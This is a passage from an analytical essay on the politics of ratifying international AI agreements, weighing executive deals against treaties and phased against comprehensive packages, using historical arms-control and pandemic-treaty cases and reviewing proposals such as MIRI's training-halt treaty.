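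How much durability is worth depends on how long a government needs the agreement. Suppose a president has three years left in office and can make an executive deal on AI today. Each new president keeps it with a probability of 50 percent. A treaty would take two years to negotiate and ratify, but each new president would keep it with a probability of 90 percent. (The numbers are invented, and neither agreement comes back once a president has ended it.)

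| Period | Expected years of the executive deal | Expected years of a treaty that is certain to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Current term and the next | 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 | 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 |
| Current term and the next two | 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 6 | 4.6 + 0.81 × 4 = 7.84 |

The executive deal is better over the shorter period even if the treaty is certain to pass, and over the longer period unless the treaty's chance of passing is above about 77 percent. The president can also make the executive deal now and seek the treaty later, which is the best choice unless the deal greatly reduces the treaty's chances. For a government that expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, this is a strong argument for making the executive deal first.

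The calculation assumes that both agreements are equally effective while they last. An executive deal may achieve less, because a government that expects the next president to withdraw will hesitate to dismantle anything it can't easily rebuild. The American president may also be unable to keep his side of the deal. Obama could promise sanctions relief because Congress had given him the power to waive sanctions. A president who promised to cap AI training would need some authority to impose the cap on American companies, and without a new law he might have to rely on their voluntary cooperation.

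Executive deals last longer when people at home would lose something if they ended. Exporters benefited from the lower tariffs abroad under the GATT, and Congress repeatedly renewed the law that supported it. The Iran deal had few such defenders in the United States, because most American companies still could not trade with Iran. Boeing was an exception. It had agreed to sell 80 aircraft to Iran's national airline and lost the sale when Trump withdrew. An AI deal that let American companies sell more chips to China under inspection would have stronger defenders from the start, though the same companies might fight a later treaty that reduced those sales.

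## Comprehensive packages and the price of votes

Companies that profit from an interim deal may fight the treaty meant to replace it. A government can avoid creating such opponents by negotiating one full treaty and holding a single vote on it. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. A treaty on several subjects can offer each pivotal bloc something it wants in return for something it would reject alone. Negotiators call this issue linkage.
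2. Presidents, legislators and campaigners have limited time and attention, and one treaty needs only one campaign.
3. Until the treaty passes nothing is in force, so nobody can tell its supporters that the job is already done.

In the data-center example, the full treaty passed through issue linkage, with the pivotal senators accepting a training cap to get inspections. After the 1963 test ban, the campaign against testing faded while tests continued underground, which shows why supporters might fear a partial success.

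It is less certain that a full treaty saves time and attention. A full treaty usually takes longer to negotiate, and everything then depends on one vote. Suppose a president could seek either two separate treaties, each with a 70 percent chance of passing, or one full treaty with a 60 percent chance. If the separate votes are independent, there is only a 49 percent chance that both treaties pass, so the full treaty is more likely to achieve everything. But there is a 91 percent chance that at least one of the separate treaties passes, while the full treaty has a 40 percent chance of leaving the country with nothing.

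Critics of large packages reply that every added clause brings its own opponents. Suppose a treaty has five clauses and 60 senators like all of them. Each clause is opposed by a different group of eight senators, who like the other four. Every clause would pass 92 to 8 in a separate vote, but the result for a single treaty depends on how strongly the 40 opponents object. If each of them values a clause he likes at +1 and the one he dislikes at -3, the whole treaty is worth +1 to him, and it passes unanimously. If the disliked clause is worth -5, all 40 vote no and the treaty fails with 60 votes, short of the two-thirds it needs. A package is therefore worth the risk for clauses that could not pass alone, provided that their opponents are willing to trade.

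### Which groups a new clause wins over

Some of the clearest successes of issue linkage come from economic talks. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Putnam, who developed his theory of two-level games partly from this deal, argues that each promise already had supporters at home who were too weak to win alone, and that the other country's concession gave them the help they needed.

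*Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (Davis, 2001) compared Japanese and European agricultural policy and similarly found that broadening the stakes of trade talks mobilized domestic lobbying for freer trade. Manufacturers have little reason to oppose farmers on rice imports unless their own sales abroad depend on the outcome.

A clause wins over an interest group only if the group believes governments will honor it. Since the 1990s the United States has added environmental clauses to its trade agreements, partly to gain the support of environmentalists. In *Organizing for Issue Linkage*, Lee collected the positions of 32 environmental groups on these clauses between 2002 and 2023. Groups with extensive ties to intergovernmental organizations tended to support the clauses, while those without such ties tended to oppose them. The pattern remained after Lee accounted for the groups' revenues,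 campaign donations and access to officials, and for the design of each agreement.

Lee argues that groups with ties to international organizations can use them to learn about violations and press for enforcement, while other groups have to trust their own government to act. The Sierra Club and Friends of the Earth were reluctant to endorse a trade agreement with Peru even after the Bush administration had committed itself to including seven environmental treaties in such deals. The Sierra Club was reluctant despite its influence in Washington, where it lobbied on an average of 96 bills a year. But a group that likes compromise may both seek out international organizations and accept trade deals, so its ties may not be the reason it accepts them.

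A clause on job losses in an AI treaty, for example, might therefore win over few labor unions if they couldn't find out whether other countries were following it. The clause could still lead more employers to oppose the treaty.

### The League of Nations and the Washington treaties

The Treaty of Versailles made peace with Germany after the First World War and created the League of Nations. Under Article 10, League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence. In March 1919, before the text was final, more than a third of the incoming Senate signed a statement asking for peace first and discussion of the League later. President Woodrow Wilson answered that he would tie the peace and the League together so closely that nobody could separate them. He was betting that senators who disliked the League would not vote against peace.

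The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, both with and without reservations. The reservations came from Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican majority leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. The most important one declared that the United States had no obligation to defend other countries' territory by military or economic means. The Senate adopted it again on March 18, 1920, by 54 votes to 26, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 261*. The next day the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with the reservations, seven votes short of two-thirds, according to The New York Times' *Senate Defeats Versailles Peace Treaty with a Vote of 49 to 35* (1920).

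Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* gives two causes for the treaty's defeat, senators' objections to Article 10 and Wilson's own conduct, so the package seems not to have failed only because one part was unacceptable. Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* recounts that Wilson took no senators to the peace talks and refused Lodge's reservations. The educational website findingDulcinea adds that he ordered his supporters to vote against the version that contained them.

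The final vote supports the explanation based on Wilson's conduct. Of the 35 senators who voted no, 23 were Democrats and 12 were Republicans, mostly "irreconcilables" who opposed the League in any form. If seven of those Democrats had defied Wilson and voted yes, the treaty would have passed by 56 votes to 28, exactly two-thirds. Other governments might well have accepted the reservations. Viscount Grey, a former British foreign secretary, had publicly argued that American membership on those terms was better than none.

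The Treaty of Versailles could probably have passed in 1920, but only after a majority had removed the obligation Wilson considered central. Senators can weaken a demanding obligation by simple majority before they vote on the rest of a treaty, so the treaty's popularity doesn't protect the obligation.

Another reason Wilson lost his bet was that senators could get peace without the League. Congress declared the war over by joint resolution in 1921, and that October the Senate approved a separate peace treaty with Germany by 66 votes to 20. Linking issues in one package wins legislators' votes only if they have no other way to get the part they want.

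Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, put Lodge and the Senate's Democratic leader, Oscar Underwood, on the American delegation to a conference on naval forces and the Pacific. The conference met in Washington from November 1921 to February 1922 and produced several treaties, including these three.

| Treaty | Main content | Senate vote, 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-Power Treaty | Limits on battleships and aircraft carriers | 74-1 |
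| Four-Power Treaty | Respect for each other's Pacific islands, and consultation in disputes | 67-27 |
| Nine-Power Treaty | Respect for China's independence and equal access to its trade | 66-0 |

The Four-Power Treaty, which reminded some senators of the League, passed with only four votes to spare, and the Senate attached a reservation stating that the treaty involved no commitment to use force. If the three treaties had been one, the naval limits would have depended on that narrow margin. They might still have passed, since the 27 opponents were five short of the number needed to block a treaty. Separation also allowed the naval limits to take effect even though a further treaty, on submarines and poison gas, failed because France never ratified it.

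The Washington treaties had other advantages over Versailles besides their separate texts. The naval limits saved money, and a Republican president was asking a Republican Senate for approval. Lodge was also defending treaties he had helped negotiate.

The governments did link the subjects when they bargained. Japan accepted a smaller battle fleet partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, and the Four-Power Treaty replaced Japan's alliance with Britain. Diplomats can therefore negotiate a comprehensive settlement and still let legislators vote on it in parts, though one legislature may approve the part it prefers and reject a part that another country needs.

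### The law of the sea

In 1958 a conference in Geneva divided the law of the sea among four conventions, on territorial waters, the high seas, fishing and the continental shelf. A separate, optional protocol would have sent disputes to the International Court of Justice. In May 1960 the Senate approved all four conventions but rejected the protocol, which won 49 votes to 30, four short of two-thirds. Because the protocol was separate, senators could refuse compulsory dispute settlement without losing the conventions, which the United States ratified in 1961.

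Other governments could choose which conventions to join too, and many joined only some. The conference had also failed to agree on how far territorial waters should extend. A second conference in 1960 fell one vote short of settling the question.

Between 1973 and 1982, negotiators drafted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea as a single package. It gave naval powers a right of passage through international straits and coastal states control over resources up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Developing countries got an international authority that would govern deep-seabed mining and share the revenue. A state that joined had to accept nearly all of this, including rules for settling disputes, because the convention forbids most reservations.

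President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. His administration liked the navigation rules but objected to the seabed rules, which limited production, required mining companies to transfer technology and did not guarantee the United States a seat on the International Seabed Authority's council. A 1994 agreement dropped the technology requirement and the production limits, and effectively guaranteed the United States a seat if it joined. President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention that October.

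The Senate has never voted on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The Foreign Relations Committee recommended approval in 2004 and again in 2007, but in 2012 opponents announced that they had 34 senators, just enough to defeat it. About 170 parties have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

The 1994 changes removed most of Reagan's stated objections but kept the international authority, and critics still disliked paying it royalties and giving it power over American companies. By then they had also found that the United States could get most of what it wanted without ratification. Since 1983 the government has treated the navigation rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention, and has claimed its own 200-mile zone. Supporters, including many Navy leaders, answer that custom can change and that a treaty is a firmer basis for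 the Navy's rights, but that argument is hard to win when ships already pass through the straits.

The package succeeded abroad but failed in the Senate. A separate treaty on navigation might have passed the Senate easily, as the 1958 conventions did. But countries on the straits and developing countries had accepted the passage rules as part of a bargain, and many of them would probably have refused to accept those rules alone. The 1958 conventions are also an imperfect comparison because they mostly wrote down existing practice and did not create an authority over seabed mining.

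The United States benefits from other countries' acceptance of the Law of the Sea Convention without having joined it. It could not benefit from an AI treaty in this way if its own companies were training the largest models, because a cap on training would achieve little without American consent. A package might help to win that consent by including something senators could not get through customary international law or a separate deal, such as inspections in China.

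### New START and votes from outside the treaty

A president can also offer legislators something outside the treaty. Such side payments don't add clauses that other countries must negotiate, but they do require money or policy concessions at home.

President Obama used side payments to win approval of New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. He needed at least nine Republican votes. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) describes how his administration courted Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, whom colleagues trusted to judge the treaty for them. Officials had at least 30 exchanges with him between August 2009 and November 2010.

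Kyl wanted more money for the country's aging nuclear weapons complex. When Obama submitted New START in May 2010, he promised $80 billion for modernization over ten years. After Republicans made large gains in the November elections, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. The administration kept its funding offer and turned to Bob Corker of Tennessee, who endorsed the treaty. Obama also assured senators in writing that it would not limit missile defense. On December 22 the Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26, six more votes than required, with 13 Republicans in favor.

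Only part of the $85 billion should count as the price of those votes, because Obama accepted that the weapons complex needed work and would have spent some of the money without a treaty. But he said the commitment went beyond what he preferred. He also could not deliver it alone, since Congress votes on the budget every year, and for 2012 it gave the weapons program less than he had requested. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the modernization programs continue.

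### The ratification premium

Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for what a president has to give legislators in exchange for their support. They argue that dovish presidents, who put less weight on military strength, have to give more than hawkish ones to get a similar arms treaty ratified. Their study uses a formal model and four historical cases, but no experiment.

In the model, each politician judges military spending by the formula

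*U* = (1 - *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its armed forces, and *f* is the rival's share. The first term is what remains for use at home. The second is the country's influence abroad, multiplied by *g*, the value the politician puts on that influence. A hawk has a higher *g* than a dove.

Suppose both countries spend 16 percent, and a treaty requires both to cut to 8 percent. The table applies the formula to three American politicians, using invented values of *g*.

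| Outcome | Dovish president (*g* = 0.36) | Pivotal senator (*g* = 0.64) | Hawkish specialist (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Both countries cut | 1.10 | 1.24 | 1.42 |
| Only the United States cuts | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

All three politicians gain if the rival complies. If it cheats, the senator and the specialist are worse off than without a treaty, but the dovish president is still slightly better off, because he wanted to spend less anyway. He would sign in either case, so the senator learns nothing from his signature about whether the rival will comply. A hawkish president would sign only if he expected compliance, so the senator could take his signature as reassurance.

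The senator can instead rely on the specialist, a colleague who knows as much about the rival as the president does. The specialist may demand a payment for endorsing the treaty, particularly if his party gains from the president's defeat. Suppose that defeat is worth 0.10 to the specialist. If the rival will comply, the treaty gives him 0.08, so he needs at least 0.02 more to endorse it. If the rival will cheat, he loses about 0.09 from the treaty, so he needs about 0.19.

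A bought endorsement can still be credible because other senators can see the payment, and a specialist who settles for a small one probably believes that the treaty is safe. The inference fails if the payment is secret or if the specialist cares more about the payment than about defense.

The model also predicts that political polarization raises the price. A larger reward for defeating the president has the same effect on a specialist's behavior as a more hawkish view of the world, and an observer usually can't tell which one is the cause. Some presidents will decide the price is too high and use an executive agreement instead.

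Kreps and colleagues compared two pairs of treaties, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Treaty | President | Main side payments | Senate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I freeze | Nixon | Submarine and bomber programs he already favored | 88-2 |
| SALT II | Carter | Growth in the defense budget of about 4 percent, up from 3 | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush | Almost none | 95-0 |
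| New START | Obama | About $85 billion for nuclear modernization | 71-26 |

Carter's main target was Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia whom other senators followed on military questions. Nunn asked for defense spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter resisted for months and then announced growth of about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Kreps and colleagues think this concession brought ratification within reach until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan two weeks later. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believes the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in August 1979.

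This is doubtful by December, because Nunn signed the 19 senators' letter of concern five days after Carter's announcement. Rowny's estimate of about 55 votes also suggests that Carter needed to secure more than one endorsement.

Bush and Obama are a closer comparison, but they faced different situations. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START had new inspection rules for senators to examine, while the Moscow Treaty relied on those of START I. Republicans in 2010 also had a partisan reason to deny a Democratic president a victory. The cases fit the theory, but they do not show how much of the price of votes was due to Obama's reputation as a dove.

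Survey experiments provide separate support. In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) found that hawkish leaders have a domestic advantage over doves when they seek better relations with an enemy. People had more confidence in a hawk's effort and saw the hawk as more moderate for making it. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed. But voters may matter less in the ratification of a technical treaty. In a Pew survey just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

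Side payments could make a phased agreement expensive, because each new ratification gives specialists another chance to ask for something. But in the model, deeper cuts also require larger payments, so a full treaty is not necessarily cheaper than two smaller ones. Extra defense spending can win over hawks because it addresses their fears, but it also offsets part of the treaty. If a president won votes for an AI training cap by funding military AI, the money would pay for more of the activity the treaty was supposed to restrain. Funding inspectors or securing models against theft would offset less of the treaty, but it might satisfy fewer hawks.

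### A pandemic treaty that waits for its annex

The Pandemic Agreement of the World Health Organization (WHO) is partly phased and partly comprehensive. WHO's member states adopted the main text at their annual World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025, but left one difficult subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, to an annex. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of their output in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

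Countries can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. So although governments have negotiated it in two phases, they will ratify it as one package.

This design protects the countries that most want the benefits. With an ordinary framework convention, rich countries could ratify the main text, gain from better disease surveillance and then reject a costly annex. Under this design, they must accept both or neither. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that at the November 2026 talks, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars."

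The drawback is that disagreement over the annex delays everything else. Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they plan to continue for up to another year. In July they still disagreed about how much companies must reveal. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries wanted to let users obtain genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries would then struggle to show which companies had used their data and owed them something in return.

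The September meeting also ended without consensus. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The ninth meeting closed on November 13 with the annex unfinished. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports progress on both access and benefits, and that three more rounds will take place between January and March.

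It is hard to tell how the delay has affected support, because no country has been able to sign. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in November that there was "strong political support" for finishing the annex, and a recent United Nations declaration had called for the same thing. Both are evidence that governments want the talks to succeed, but they come from supporters and do not commit any legislature. President Trump ordered the United States, the most important absentee, out of WHO and ended its part in the negotiations in January 2025. That was months before the Assembly adopted the main text, so the delay did not cause the country's absence.

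But opponents have used the delay against the agreement. Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO, presents the missed deadline as a failure and warns that Canada's cabinet could ratify without a vote in Parliament. Legislators who might have approved the agreement soon after the Covid-19 pandemic will now consider it in 2027 at the earliest, when fewer voters may see preparing for another pandemic as urgent. Tedros has urged negotiators to accept a workable system now and strengthen it with experience. That would get the agreement to legislatures sooner, but developing countries would have to give up their power to hold back the rest of the agreement and trust that the improvements will follow.

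## Phased and comprehensive proposals for AI

Researchers and campaigners have written most of the detailed drafts for limiting the most capable AI systems, whereas the governments negotiating the Pandemic Agreement are arguing over an official text. The AI proposals range from a worldwide halt to technical talks that would never lead to a treaty. Depending on the proposal, they would need anywhere from no Senate votes to about ten.

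### A halt in one treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has produced the most detailed comprehensive proposal. Its researchers expect artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. In November 2025 its staff published a full treaty text, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI systems.

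The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, or a trillion trillion calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The ban's limit is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already in public use when the draft appeared, took about four times as much computing to train.

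Governments would also have to find the world's AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would move into a monitored facility. The draft restricts research on better training methods as well, because they could let developers build equally capable AI with less computing power.

The chip rules are an example of staged obligations under one treaty. Inspectors would begin with the largest clusters, and the deadlines would roughly match the time a cluster needs to complete a banned training run.

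| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring (in H100 equivalents) | Time for the smallest of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | More than 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | More than 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | More than 16 | 2 years |

A cluster of 100,000 chips could reach the limit in less than three hours, so the draft calls for governments to start tracking large data centers before the treaty takes effect.

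The Senate would approve this whole schedule in one vote, along with a procedure for changing it. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, could amend the treaty by consensus. A technical body could change the training limits unless the council vetoed the change. MIRI's *Summary* adds that in an emergency, the head of this body could change key limits for up to 30 days. The United States could therefore block any lasting change it disliked. But the executive branch would presumably hold the American seat on the council, and senators might never vote on an amendment that the president accepted. They would probably demand an assurance that important changes would come back to the Senate, like the one McConnell obtained on climate targets in 1992.

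Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders and the public come to understand the danger. They also argue that a halt could appeal to people who don't fear extinction but worry about mass unemployment, misuse of AI or war. The cap would then offer several groups something they want, as a package deal does, but without extra clauses.

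But the opposition could be just as broad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI, cede the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. A senator who shares their estimate of the danger would accept these drawbacks, but each is a reason to vote no for a senator who thinks the danger is remote.

### The same treaty, reached in stages

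Because the treaty lacks political support, an appendix to the MIRI draft describes six stages by which governments might reach it. The appendix calls these stages a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation.

In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI to attack power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and both countries begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and notify each other before very large training runs. In the third, they negotiate the limits and test ways of verifying how chips are used, and in the fourth, the treaty takes effect. The last two stages cover safety research during the halt and, eventually, the safe development of superintelligence.

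In the United States, a president could probably complete the first three stages without a vote. The staged version therefore needs one ratification, as the draft treaty does, and the vote still covers the hardest obligation. However, senators would have different information when they vote.

The third stage could help most with that vote, because doubtful senators would learn more from a test of chip verification at real data centers than from a declaration or a secure channel.

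### The objection to starting small

MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its website offers another treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, with the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The main difference for ratification is that a 15-member Executive Council would control the limit. The council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and decide most matters by majority. Other countries could outvote the United States to set a stricter limit, and senators would probably find that much harder to accept than a council where the United States has a veto.

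The book's draft also denies AI chips to countries that stay out, unlike the Montreal Protocol, whose trade rules restricted only certain chemicals. The threat of losing access to chips would give a reluctant legislature a strong reason to ratify once most chip-making countries had joined, but it would do little to persuade the first few countries, especially the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

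A note to the draft suggests that governments would in practice split its provisions among several treaties, as they did with nuclear weapons. Separate agreements created the inspection agency, restricted the spread of weapons and cut the superpowers' arsenals. So even this comprehensive proposal might need several ratifications.

According to another note, governments may prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of a later halt. The MIRI draft advises against this on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late. This objection to delay has some support in an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, if governments spent five years on preliminary steps, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. A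 run of about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is too small to be monitored under the draft, could then produce abilities that had required 10²⁴ FLOP.

A treaty with the same effect would therefore have to cover far smaller computers after five years than it would now. More companies and universities would come under it, and each could complain to its senators. Waiting could make the second vote harder even if the first agreement worked well. The estimate is an average of past progress, which may not continue. The objection also applies to governments that refuse small steps and spend the same five years failing to agree on a full treaty.

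Another argument against modest requests is that they make campaigners less persuasive. A campaigner who warns that AI could kill everyone and then asks only for a reporting rule gives people a reason to doubt the warning. Legislators who pass the rule can say they have acted. The campaigner has also asked nobody to support a ban, so no coalition for one exists when an accident or a new discovery makes a ban possible.

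The climate experiments partly support this argument, since a weak pledge or a green "nudge" reduced support for stronger measures. But the nudge lost that effect when people learned how little it would achieve, so campaigners could ask for a reporting rule while saying that it would not prevent a catastrophe. The ozone case also counts against the argument, because limits too weak to solve the problem still changed what companies wanted. The argument is persuasive against small steps that their sponsors describe as sufficient, but much weaker against steps that test verification or give companies a reason to want stronger rules.

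### A treaty that allows a pause

Governments could agree on the conditions under which they would stop large training runs, instead of banning them now. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a "conditional" treaty of this kind in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers that use more than a certain amount of computing power for training would undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

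A conditional treaty, in which audits determine whether AI development must pause, would need one ratification, though the pause might come years later or never. Senators who disagree about the danger could both vote for it. One who thinks AI is safe would expect the audits to confirm this, while one who expects a catastrophe would value the power to stop it. Senators likewise approved the 1992 climate convention for opposite reasons, but that convention left binding limits for a later vote, whereas the conditional treaty would let auditors decide whether to trigger the pause.

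Its appeal, like that of a verification trial, therefore depends on how often the audits would give the right answer. Current tests may not be good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

If the evidence is unclear, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to show that their systems are safe, so an inconclusive audit would stop the training run. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that regulators will have to show danger, so the run would continue. He recommends designing tests that would convince policymakers, such as a randomized trial of whether an AI system helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Such tests could also persuade senators, but the treaty would have to state the burden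 of proof before they voted. Supporters might be tempted to leave it vague to win support from both sides, as the climate negotiators did with emissions targets.

The proposals also differ on which training runs to cover. Miotti and Wasil would start at 10²¹ FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. The EU's AI Act already imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so European legislators would find it easier to approve a treaty with that threshold, just as the American law on HFCs made the Kigali vote easier. The United States had a reporting rule at 10²⁶ FLOP under President Biden, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that contained it.

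### A framework with protocols

Two proposals begin with a framework convention. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for a Canadian think tank, lists nine possible protocols, on subjects from sharing the benefits of AI to its military use. A country that joined the convention and all nine protocols would make ten ratification decisions.

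They would negotiate a safety protocol first and adopt it as early as possible. It would sort AI systems into four tiers by risk:

| Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No coordinated restrictions |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a license that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until it can be made safe enough |

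Cass-Beggs and colleagues think governments may find it easier to agree on safety than on other AI questions, because every society wants to avoid a catastrophe. They have a point about the aim, but the third tier would take the most valuable systems away from private companies and give them to an international laboratory. Senators could approve the convention with little controversy and still reject the laboratory protocol. If the president submitted both together, opponents of the laboratory would have to accept or reject the two as a package, which would give up the flexibility the design was meant to provide.

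In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas accept that framework conventions often disappoint. Some governments treat the minimum duties as the most they need to do. Protocols can also take years to enter into force. Kyoto and Paris did so 11 and 22 years after the climate convention, and the first two protocols to the biodiversity convention took 10 and 21 years. The ozone protocol entered into force within months of its convention.

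The framework design may not have caused these delays. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they are already deadlocked, so the next negotiation would have been hard anyway. A single treaty on the same subject might have taken just as long, or failed.

One proposal is a hybrid convention that would cover AI broadly but include firm, verifiable obligations wherever governments already agree. It would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and give members economic benefits such as access to one another's markets. But a deadline cannot ensure that governments agree on a protocol or that legislatures ratify it. A deadline for chemical weapons talks in the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, would not have persuaded the Soviet Union to admit inspectors in the 1970s.

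The hybrid puts more of the difficult decisions into the first vote. How many it can include depends on what governments agree on, and Villalobos and Maas are too hopeful about that. They point to UN resolutions supporting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and suggest that a convention could ban highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Governments can vote for that phrase without giving anything up, but a ban on systems that plan would stop companies from building the agents they hope to sell, so those companies would lobby against ratification.

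### What the Council of Europe convention tests

Governments have turned only one of these designs, the Council of Europe's AI convention, into a binding text. It covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Of its 21 signatories, only the EU had ratified it by late 2026, so it needed four more ratifications to enter into force.

Governments accepted these duties partly because of what the convention leaves out. Villalobos and Maas list exceptions for private companies, national security, national defense and work on systems before release. Governments that join have to address the risks from private companies, but they can choose how. A country could ratify the convention without restricting any frontier training runs, because these usually involve a private company and an unreleased system, and two of the exceptions can apply to them. Others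 may apply if the model has military uses.

Villalobos and Maas add that most of the duties repeat existing international rules. They also criticize the closed membership. Countries that did not help negotiate the text can join only after it enters into force, and only if every member agrees. China was not among the negotiators, so the convention can't show whether American legislators would accept limits on American AI in return for limits on Chinese AI.

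It is too early to say that ratifying the convention has built support for anything stronger, and no votes on frontier AI are known to have changed because of the convention. The European Parliament approved it by a large majority, but the EU had already imposed tougher rules on AI companies through its own law, which suggests that domestic regulation made the convention easy to accept.

The convention's broad duties were easy to sign, but the convention has not quite shown that such duties are easy to ratify. Most signatories have had little reason to hurry, because a treaty that requires few changes attracts few determined opponents or supporters. Von Stein's finding that soft climate commitments attracted many countries suggests that more ratifications will come, including from governments that would refuse a training cap.

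Better evidence would be a company, party or parliament that opposed frontier limits before ratification and accepted them afterwards because of something the convention did. A proposal by members to amend the convention to cover frontier development would also count. Until one of these happens, a growing number of ratifications would be weak evidence about the prospects for a cap.

### Talks that lead to no treaty

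The smallest proposal is for a regular exchange of technical information, not a treaty. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution in July, argued that the new US-China dialogue on AI should take this form. Experts would compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they prevent misuse, and the two countries would not trade concessions.

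MacCarthy and Schonander reject more ambitious plans for the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants it to lead to constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks it could define red lines for matters such as cyberattacks and biological security. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines only after a long period of building confidence. Their model is Biden and Xi Jinping's 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country was willing to make that statement for its own reasons.

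MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings plan needs no ratification and could survive in a hostile Congress. It would keep export controls on AI chips out of the talks, so politicians who want to tighten those controls could still support technical cooperation. McGuire supports both tighter controls and cooperation. The plan also promises not to pursue a treaty, so senators who would oppose any first step towards a training cap have less to fear from it than from MIRI's early stages. Both proposals begin with officials sharing information, but MIRI has said publicly that its stages lead to a cap.

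Talks in which neither side gives anything up would produce little evidence for a later vote. They could still help less directly, by developing tests that a conditional treaty would need or by convincing officials in both countries that they face the same danger.

The table shows how many Senate votes each proposal would probably require if binding texts go to the Senate as treaties and the president handles earlier steps alone. Congress might also have to pass laws to apply the limits to American companies.

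| Proposal | What comes first | What comes later | Likely Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, staged version | Declaration, disclosures and verification tests | Training ban, chip monitoring and research limits | 1 |
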